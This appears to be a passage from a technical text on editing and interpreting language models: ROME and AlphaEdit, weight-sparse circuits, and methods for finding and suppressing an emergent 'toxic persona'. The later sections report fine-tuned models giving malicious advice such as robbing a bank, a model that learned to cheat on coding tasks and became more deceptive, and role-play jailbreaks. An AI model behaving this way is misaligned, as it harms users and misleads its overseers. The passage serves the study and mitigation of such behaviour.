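Even for the edited fact itself, the measured success rate depends heavily on the test. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used editing methods to correct models' wrong answers, then tested the edited models as one would test any question-answering system. For Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods corrected an average of 38.5 per cent of the answers, compared with about 96 per cent in the usual editing tests. Two methods that attach extra modules to the model lowered the 38.5 per cent average, while a refined version of ROME reached 58.5 per cent.

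The researchers traced the gap to four habits in earlier tests. Testers used the same prompt for editing and testing. They also used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of an answer while it produces the rest. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model receives "Horacio" and only has to add "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name. Testers cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid whatever came next. They also gave partial credit for matching some of the words.

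Several of Yang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3-8b, put in sequence, show how ROME's score falls as each habit goes:

| Test conditions, each added to those above | ROME's score |
|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% |
| Task instructions precede the question | 93.0% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 78.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% |

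The largest loss comes at the last step. Edited models often gave the right answer, then spoiled it by repeating it or adding something false. One answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

People who maintain a model would also need to make many edits over time. After 1,000 successive edits, ROME's success rate under the realistic test was 0.1 per cent in each of three models. Under the lenient test, it was still only 3 to 11 per cent. The edits also made the models answer almost all unrelated questions wrongly. A form of fine-tuning kept 40.5 per cent of its edits on average, but it too severely damaged unrelated answers.

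The formula helps explain this, because the unwanted changes to overlapping keys add up across edits. ROME's derivation also assumes that *W* is the best fit for the existing keys, which becomes less true as edits accumulate. In a smaller test with MEMIT, Yang and colleagues inserted 100 facts in five batches of 20. The first batch had a high success rate initially, but it dropped sharply as more batches were added, and the later batches started with lower success rates.

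### Editing only in directions that other facts don't use

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent this damage by restricting the directions to which an edit may respond. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a grid *K*₀ and look for its null space, the directions at right angles to all of them. A grid *P* projects any change *Δ* onto these directions, so that *Δ* *P* *K*₀ = 0. Therefore

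(*W* + *Δ* *P*) *K*₀ = *W* *K*₀,

and the layer returns the same values as before for all the protected keys, however large the edit. When further edits follow, the method also penalises changes to the keys of earlier ones.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose an editor wants to protect (0.6, 0.8). The only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6). The key (1, 0) lies partly along that direction, so the editor can still change its value. But if the editor also protects (0, 1), no direction is at right angles to both, so no edit is possible.

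The same problem arises in a real layer, because 100,000 keys in a space of far fewer dimensions can easily leave no direction free. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the sampled keys have only small components along it, with a cut-off of 0.01 on the standard mathematical measure. The protection is therefore approximate and covers only what the sample represents. Their results after 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3, a model with eight billion weights, show both the gain and its limits. These results use the lenient CounterFact scores, on which a model that had lost all its knowledge would get about 50 per cent.

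| LLaMA3 after 2,000 edits | Edited facts | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit does far better than the older methods, but the score for facts about similar subjects still falls by more than 20 points. An editor would most want to protect these facts, and their keys are the most likely to overlap with those of the edited facts.

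In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed these scores and tried the method on other models and with more edits. It worked on Qwen2.5, but fewer than half of the edits succeeded on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. They suspect that the way these models arrange or rescale their activations breaks the method's assumptions, though they haven't shown this directly.

At 5,000 edits, the success rate fell to between 48 and 49 per cent in all four models the researchers tested, no better than chance. They suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions. But at 10,000 edits GPT-J was back at 97.8 per cent, which is hard to explain if the directions had run out, since further edits wouldn't free any. The researchers leave open whether the recovery is real or an evaluation error.

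The harm to general abilities is clearer in Llama3-8B, which was initially the most capable of the four. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models produced incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, although their CounterFact scores for the edited facts, rewordings and similar subjects matched the published ones. Part of the cause seemed to be a fault in the code that generates text. Working around the fault improved the unedited models' text, but the edited models' text remained incoherent. The researchers could not establish whether editing caused this. If it did, a model can pass the usual tests for thousands of edits and still be unable to write a coherent sentence about any of them.

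### What a working edit shows about understanding

An edit tests an explanation only if a wrong explanation would make the edit fail. ROME's success is therefore weak evidence of where a model stores a fact, because edits also succeed in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

The results give better support to the idea that a layer behaves like a table with the subject as its key. New facts carry over to rewordings that name the same subject, and the layer's formula predicts which other subjects an edit will change. A wrong account of the layer would be unlikely to predict both correctly. ROME's explanation therefore does reasonably well on the intervention test for a single edit and a single layer. It can't predict what the rest of the model will do with the new value, and the errors in implied facts and the rambling answers arise there.

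AlphaEdit's guarantee has the same limit. It covers only the output of the edited layers for a sample of keys, so even if the guarantee were exact, it wouldn't prove anything about answers that depend on other keys. People also couldn't rebuild the stored fact from the explanation, because a search produces the numbers that stand for "is in Rome" and nobody can interpret them.

This much understanding may be enough to correct one wrong answer if the editor can check the result. Before using the model to plan a trip to the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the editor would have to check the country, the airport and the language separately, because a correct answer about the city is only weak evidence that the others are correct.

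## Language models trained with few connections so that people can read them

Editing methods such as ROME and AlphaEdit have to work around any overlap between subjects that training has left in a model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They built small language models in which almost every weight is exactly zero. A zero weight has no effect, so each neuron has only a few connections for a person to follow.

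### How training removes most connections

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2 that continue Python code. Training begins with all the weights in use. After each adjustment, the training program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each grid of weights and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer over roughly the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

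The triangle of features suggests why training with few connections discourages superposition. Its three arrows have six coordinates in total, and only one is zero, so a network needs five weights to write the features into the layer and five more to read them. If the layer had a third dimension, each feature could have its own, and the network would need only three weights for writing and three for reading. Dimensions are scarce in an ordinary network, but the researchers can widen the layers of a sparse network without using more of its limited connections.

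Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights are a straightforward way to rule out the interference weights that come with overlapping features. He and his colleagues are more cautious in their paper, where they report that circuits for harder tasks still had concepts spread over several neurons that also did other things, though much less than in ordinary models.

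### Cutting a model down to one task

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. To find the circuit for a task, they pruned the model, removing as much of it as possible while it still did the task. The parts kept or removed are called nodes. A node is a single neuron or channel, and a channel is one of the numbers that layers pass on or that attention computes. A program searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15 when all other nodes were fixed at their average over the training text. This loss corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about *e*^−0.15, or 86 per cent.

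Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary (dense) model that predicts code equally well. At any given loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's.

### How one model closes a quotation

A Python programmer can write 'hello' or "hello", but the closing mark has to match the opening one. In one sparse model, the circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

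1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, however many words have come since.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the text.
4. A positive signal makes the model output a double mark, and a negative signal a single one.

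In an example with invented numbers, the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and each of two words after it gets 0. Since *e*⁵ is about 148 and *e*⁰ is 1, the mark receives 148/150 of the attention, or about 99 per cent. If the second neuron's signal is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.99 or −0.99 respectively. The words in between hardly matter because they receive so little attention.

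To check that a circuit like this is sufficient, the researchers ablated everything else, and the model still did the task. To check that it is necessary, they ablated only the circuit, and performance collapsed. Either result alone would be weaker evidence. If a model had two ways of closing a string, one could be sufficient even though the model mostly used the other. Removing the embeddings of all tokens would also break the task, but it wouldn't explain how the model does it.

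The researchers also tested their simplifying assumption that the query, the last token's side of the attention score, is constant. Holding it constant on all kinds of text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero, so the assumption is only slightly inaccurate.

An editor could use this account to make the model close strings with the wrong mark, by reversing the sign of the weight that carries the second neuron's signal to the head. The side effects are harder to predict, because the two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Also, only some nodes in the circuit keep the same meaning on all the training text.

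### Predicting an input that fools the model

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. A list inside another list needs two, as in 1, 2. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

This is an odd way to count, because an average also depends on the length of the text. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15, the circuit would behave like this:

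| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets the model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | One (correct) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | Two (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | One (wrong) |
| Simple list after a comment with two unclosed brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.2 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them. The long list caused errors in the complete model as well as in the pruned circuit. It also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that dense models count brackets in a similar way. This is a demanding form of the prediction test, because someone who had only watched the model close ordinary lists would have no reason to expect either error.

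The account of this circuit is less complete than the one for quotation marks. The researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The channels they describe have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. For a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, they could describe only a rough two-step method. The researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

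### Circuits that pruning creates

Searching for the smallest circuit can also produce one that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. He confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but he also gave the pruning program a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

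Removing parts of a network is therefore a way to program it. A search that can choose among thousands of parts may find a combination that performs almost any task, much as Wang and Veitch's search found edits that worked in randomly chosen attention heads.

In another test, Drori used sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", which should continue with "her". The two people in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so two rules worked: match the first person's gender, or take the opposite of the second's. The full model was also right 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule, but pruning often found only the second.

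Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. He also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, and he thinks averaging may give more faithful but larger circuits. If pruning has assembled a circuit that the full model doesn't depend on, the test of necessity may reveal it. But the test doesn't show that the nodes do the same job in the pruned and full models, and Drori found nodes whose meaning changed after pruning. One reader of his post proposed ablating the worst possible combination of the discarded nodes instead of all of them, which resembles the condition the Goodfire group sets for its weight components. The objection doesn't apply to the bracket predictions, at least for long lists, because the full model made the predicted error.

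### Descriptions of single weights

Another way to avoid the problem is to study weights without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ablated one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed in a large body of text. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. According to its rule for one weight in the OpenAI model, the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

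To score a rule, they ablate the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and then only where it applies. Suppose that ablating the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If the loss rises by only 0.0001 when the weight is kept where the rule applies, the rule accounts for 90 per cent of the effect. If the loss rises by 0.0009 when the weight is ablated only where the rule applies, 10 per cent of the effect lies outside the rule. A rule passes if it accounts for at least 75 per cent of the effect, if at most 25 per cent lies outside it, and if it applies to no more than half of the text. It must also pass reliably on ten samples of text that weren't used to write it.

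| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

An editor can use such a rule to predict which texts will be affected by removing the weight and which will mostly stay the same. That is part of what the intervention test requires. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so it is less helpful for choosing a new value. 85 per cent of the sparse model's nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Some of them may have a clear role that the rules can't express, since the rules are based only on nearby tokens.

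### The price of readability

Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, whereas GPT-J has six billion.

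The researchers estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an equally capable dense model. Much of this inefficiency comes from the hardware, because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that handle solid blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. Better programs could recover some of the loss, but the researchers expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and that nobody will be able to train a leading model this way. They hope instead to train a sparse model as capable as GPT-3.

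A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists cost and scale as unsolved problems. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a design that limits how many neurons are active at once instead of how many weights exist. Most of its neurons respond to a single thing, and moderately wider layers can make up for the lost accuracy, but this design also requires training a new model.

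### Training a network for later edits

People could also train a network to be easy to edit without making it readable. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) trained image classifiers so that a language model could more easily edit their weights later. A typical request was to move one bird species to another class. The language model received measurements from five example images and 64 images whose labels should stay the same. It could read and overwrite weights, but not train the classifier.

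In early trials, the language model mostly changed the final layer. This layer has a row of weights for each class, and the class's score is the dot product of that row with the image's features. A simple edit picks a direction *d* in which the species differs from other images, then changes two rows:

new class: row + *β* *d*
old class: row − *β* *d*

Suppose the old class leads by 3 points, and the species' features have a dot product of 4 with *d*. With *β* = 0.5, the new class gains 2 points and the old one loses 2, so the new class leads by 1. An image whose features are at right angles to *d* keeps the same scores.

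Edit-Ready Training makes such edits temporarily while the classifier trains. After each edit, it checks whether other images of the species move to the new class and unrelated images keep their class. It then adjusts the original weights to reduce both kinds of error, and discards the edit. This is meant to produce a network that gives each concept a direction few other images share.

The score in the table is the share of target images that an edit corrects minus the share of other images that it spoils, averaged over nine combinations of data, task and network. Language models from OpenAI and Anthropic made the edits.

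| Training of the classifier | Edits by GPT-6 Astra | Edits by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Rehearsing a step of further training | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Edit-Ready Training | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Preparation clearly improves on standard training, but its lead over the older rehearsal method could be due to chance. Most of the gain comes from networks that were hard to edit. In one case, Claude's score rose from 0.33 to 0.76, but in four of the nine combinations preparation added little on average. The finished edits lowered the classifier's overall accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, regardless of how it had been trained.

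These networks are easier to change, but changing them doesn't require understanding them better. Both editors almost always worked on the final layer, without an explanation of how the earlier layers recognise a bird. Edit rehearsal is more useful when an edit only needs to work, but sparse training is more useful for understanding why it works.

### Models that already exist

Neither kind of training explains an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with bridges that translate activations between them at each layer. They designed the training so that a run could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, while still matching the dense model's predictions.

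They then chose a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. They computed the change that would turn a double mark into a single one, used the bridge to translate it for the dense model, and added it to that model's activations. The probability that the dense model would output a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

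The dense model therefore seems to represent the type of quotation mark in a way that researchers can locate using the sparse model. But the researchers steered the dense model rather than editing it directly. To edit it directly, someone would need to know which of its weights compute the type, and the bridge doesn't identify them. The researchers call the results preliminary, and both models had only four layers.

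Deleting most of a trained model's weights takes less computation. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, did this to image classifiers and found that the remaining weights formed more separate groups, but the circuits for recognising particular classes had no fewer nodes than before, and slightly more in the main experiments.

Deleting parts of a model can also change how a mechanism works without an obvious sign. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) studied a well-known GPT-2 circuit that identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. After she removed 30 per cent of the ordinary neurons, all 26 of the circuit's attention heads remained, but some now pushed the model towards the wrong name, and it chose correctly only 17.7 per cent of the time. By a standard measure of text prediction, this model was less damaged than one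 that had lost attention heads at random.

Other methods start with a trained model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most attention connections while keeping the original loss, and reports far smaller circuits. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites existing weights as products of sparse matrices, which according to Zhang also gives smaller circuits at equal fidelity. Such methods may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary language models describe a computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons.

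A sparse model helps people understand an existing model mainly by suggesting hypotheses about it. The bracket circuit led to a correct prediction about dense models that nobody had analyzed, so some mechanisms occur in both kinds of model. But someone who wanted to correct how GPT-J closes lists would still have to find the responsible weights and check what else they do.

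## Finding and removing an unwanted persona in a language model

Gao and colleagues steered a dense model between two kinds of quotation mark. Other researchers try to steer ordinary language models on much broader traits, such as malice or a tendency to flatter. They can't read the weights behind such a trait, so they look for a direction in the activations associated with it.

Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions that weren't about programming.

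*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers made copies of the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

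The researchers also took models that write out their reasoning before they answer and trained them by rewarding bad answers. Some of these models wrote that they were playing a "bad boy persona". This suggested that fine-tuning had strengthened a persona, meaning a character with consistent traits that the model can imitate.

### Splitting activations into features

To see what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations *h* as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. Leaving out a constant, it computes

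*a*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)
*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *a*ᵢ measures how strongly candidate feature *i* is present, and *d*ᵢ is the direction of that feature. Training adjusts *e*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ so that the sum comes close to the original activations, while only a few *a*ᵢ are above zero for any one input. An autoencoder can learn far more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can in principle separate features that are in superposition.

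In the triangle of features from the first section, an autoencoder could use the three arrows as both *e* and *d*, with every *b* set to zero. If only feature 2 is present, the readings are 0, 1 and 0, and the sum equals the activations. If features 2 and 3 are both present, the activations are (−1, 0) and the readings are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The sum is (−0.5, 0), so the autoencoder identifies the right features but halves the activations.

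Nobody tells an autoencoder which features to look for. People find out afterwards what a direction might represent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Because this can mislead, as it did with random directions in BERT, researchers check a feature by steering along its direction with a chosen strength *α*:

steered *h* = *h* + *α* *d*.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration from 2024, is a simple example. Researchers increased the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside the model Claude. When someone asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The change clearly affected what the model wrote about, but the model also mentioned the bridge in most replies where it was irrelevant.

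### The features that fine-tuning strengthened

Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million candidate features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned copies on 44 test questions and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen.
2. They kept about 1,000 features with large rises.
3. They steered the original model towards each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Steering misaligned copies away from the ten reduced their misalignment.
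4. They read the texts that activated the ten features most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. The researchers called it the toxic persona. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

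Their explanation starts with pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue huge amounts of ordinary text. To predict what a villain in a story will say, the model has to represent villains. Fine-tuning on insecure code can then reduce the loss by strengthening its representation of a villain, because a villain would probably write such code. But a villain would also do many other harmful things, so the model's behaviour gets worse outside coding too.

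Some of the evidence for this comes from models in which the toxic persona feature was more active but the misalignment test detected nothing. Wang and colleagues trained models on different proportions of correct and incorrect examples. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad, but the feature was already much more active at 5 per cent, when the models still scored zero on the test. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the same test even though other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

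*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with public weights. Steering single features made up to 62 per cent of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and steering also brought misaligned models nearly back to their original rates of misalignment. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for texts connected with these features. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful power, as the explanation would predict.

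Wang and colleagues also found that no single feature accounts for all the bad behaviour. Steering towards the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods, while steering towards one of the sarcasm features did increase falsehoods. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice differed in which features became active and in how they misbehaved.

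### A direction from two averages

Training an autoencoder with millions of features takes a lot of computation, and someone still has to find the relevant features. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a quicker method called persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language.

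Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, set out the steps. A model answers the same questions twice, once with an instruction to be evil and once with an instruction to be helpful. A second model checks that the answers fit the instructions. The persona vector *e* is the difference between the average activations:

*e* = average *h* over evil answers − average *h* over helpful answers.

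Anything the two sets of answers share, such as the topic, mostly cancels out. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the average activations are (3, 1) for evil answers and (1, 1) for helpful ones. The persona vector is then (2, 0). Subtracting it once from an evil answer's activations of (3, 2) gives (1, 2), which is similar to a helpful answer's activations.

Subtracting the vector from a harmless answer with activations of (1, 2) gives (−1, 2), which resembles neither average. Steering by a fixed amount moves every input equally, whether or not the trait was there. Ablating the direction avoids this by setting the first coordinate to zero for both answers, but it also deletes anything else the model represents along that coordinate.

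### Keeping a trait out during training

Steering a finished model leaves the unwanted trait in its weights, so the trait returns when the steering stops. Chen and colleagues therefore also proposed preventive steering, which adds the unwanted persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. A simplified calculation shows how adding the vector could keep the model from learning a trait such as evil.

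Suppose a model fits a set of bad examples best when its activations have a component of 5 along the evil direction, and that this component starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 5. If someone adds 5 to the activations during training, the weights don't have to produce any of it, and the component is back at 0 when the addition stops. If someone adds only 3, training changes the weights to produce the other 2. This calculation assumes that the trait affects training only through this direction.

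Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse. Throughout training, it removes the directions for an unwanted concept from both the activations and the calculation of weight updates. Training then can't reduce the loss by strengthening the concept along those directions, so the model has to fit the examples another way. Both methods depend on first finding the directions through which the model would otherwise learn the trait.

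Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared concept ablation fine-tuning with preventive steering in nine experiments on several model families. The training data in each experiment had one trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. One dataset recommended dangerous sports in French, and the model was supposed to learn to use French but not a general disregard for safety. On average, concept ablation fine-tuning balanced these two goals less well than preventive steering, although the margins of error were wide.

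The researchers also tested an even simpler method, the inoculation prompt, which tells the model to misbehave during training and is left out afterwards. On average it balanced the two traits about as well as preventive steering. But it was among the weakest methods for traits that the model couldn't or wouldn't show on request, where preventive steering worked in two experiments out of three. The trait could also remain in the model and return when a later prompt resembled the training instruction, or even when it stated the opposite.

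### A few good examples instead

A developer could also deal with emergent misalignment without looking inside the model. Wang and colleagues further trained the copy of GPT-4o that they had trained on insecure code, this time using secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, representing a single ambiguous case. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5 per cent of answers were misaligned after the same number of steps.

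The health advice mainly suppressed the general malice. At the end of training, the copy trained on it still wrote insecure code more often than the copy trained on secure code. On a wider range of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to their original levels even after 180 training steps.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples also seemed to undo misalignment almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad examples. When the lengths were matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. OpenAI's result may not have the same cause, but anyone repeating it should check the lengths of the good and bad examples.

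Kaczér and colleagues compared preventive steering directly with adding good examples to the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on four sets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They chose good examples either at random or by comparing models: an example was useful if deliberately misaligned models found its answer much less likely than an aligned model did. Averaging their published figures over the four sets gives this picture:

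| Safeguard during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the training topic | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| 5% good examples, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% good examples, chosen by comparing models | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

All the safeguards nearly eliminated the general misalignment, and preventive steering also produced the most coherent answers. The researchers regard steering's lower figure in the middle column as a drawback. They use the narrow fault to test whether fine-tuning still takes effect, which matters to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. Someone who wanted safe medical advice would prefer the lower figure.

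A clearer drawback of preventive steering appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Normally this training raised a smaller model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66 to 91 per cent. With weak preventive steering, accuracy stayed at 66 per cent, and with strong steering it fell to 38 per cent. The method may fail here because the model has to learn from answers it writes while the evil vector is influencing it. Adding 5 per cent of good examples left accuracy at 91 per cent.

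For preventing emergent misalignment, then, knowing a direction has no clear advantage over choosing some of the training data well. But good examples can't provide the early warning that Wang and colleagues got from the toxic persona feature when the usual tests still showed nothing wrong.

### What else steering changes

Training on good examples also did well in a broader comparison. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark in which plain prompting clearly beat steering, tested 500 concepts on two Gemma models. Fully fine-tuning the smaller model on examples of a concept scored 0.676 out of 2, nearly three times as much as steering along a difference of averages, but the researchers had the resources to test this on only 20 concepts.

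The scoring explains why strong steering does badly. The total is the harmonic mean of the marks for concept, fluency and following the instruction. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5,

but an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing. A model that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore fails.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each direction recognises its concept. They trained a simple classifier for each concept, and on average the classifier's direction ranked a text with the concept above one without it 94 per cent of the time. Steering along the same direction scored only 0.098. A direction can therefore be excellent for detecting a concept but very poor for controlling it, much as causal tracing could find the activations that carry a fact without showing where to edit it.

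Other side effects are harder to notice because they affect behaviour nobody meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination (making up facts) and used preventive steering against it. They also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from a standard safety test.

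| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, without steering | With the strongest steering | Hallucination score with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Fine-tuning without steering had raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100 per cent, so steering against hallucination reduced hallucination much less than it reduced compliance with harmful requests. Coherence didn't fall, and scores on a broad test of knowledge varied by at most 2.1 points as the researchers changed the steering strength, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have missed the largest effect.

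This side effect was welcome, and it may have arisen because the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and steering prevented some of that damage. When Tang and colleagues steered against flattery instead, the share of harmful requests that succeeded with Llama rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent. For the larger Qwen model, results did not change on one safety test and improved slightly on a second, but unsafe answers rose from 42 to 59 per cent on a third. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

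Steering can also push the intended trait the wrong way. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, report that steering with a difference of averages does this on many inputs. They calculated how sharply a model's behaviour responds when the steering vector changes slightly in each direction. When they steered only along the sharpest directions, behaviour moved the wrong way on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs. Removing these directions from the original vector typically shortened it by less than 3 per cent and made the model's response much less erratic. So a very small part of a steering vector can make its effects unreliable, and nobody would notice that part by inspecting the vector.

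### Moving the change into the weights

Some researchers have used the idea behind steering to calculate a lasting edit. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes contrastive weight steering. It starts with two short fine-tuning runs on the same model, one that encourages a behaviour and one that encourages its opposite. If *W* stands for the original weights, and *W*₊ and *W*₋ for the results of the two runs, the edit is

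new *W* = *W* + *k* [(*W*₊ − *W*) − (*W*₋ − *W*)],

where *k* sets its strength and a negative *k* reverses it. Suppose that one weight starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.60 in both runs, perhaps because both sets of examples are in the same style. The two changes cancel, and the edit leaves that weight at 0.50. Another weight starts at 0.20 and ends at 0.25 in one run and 0.15 in the other. The difference is 0.10, so with *k* = 1 the edit raises this weight to 0.30.

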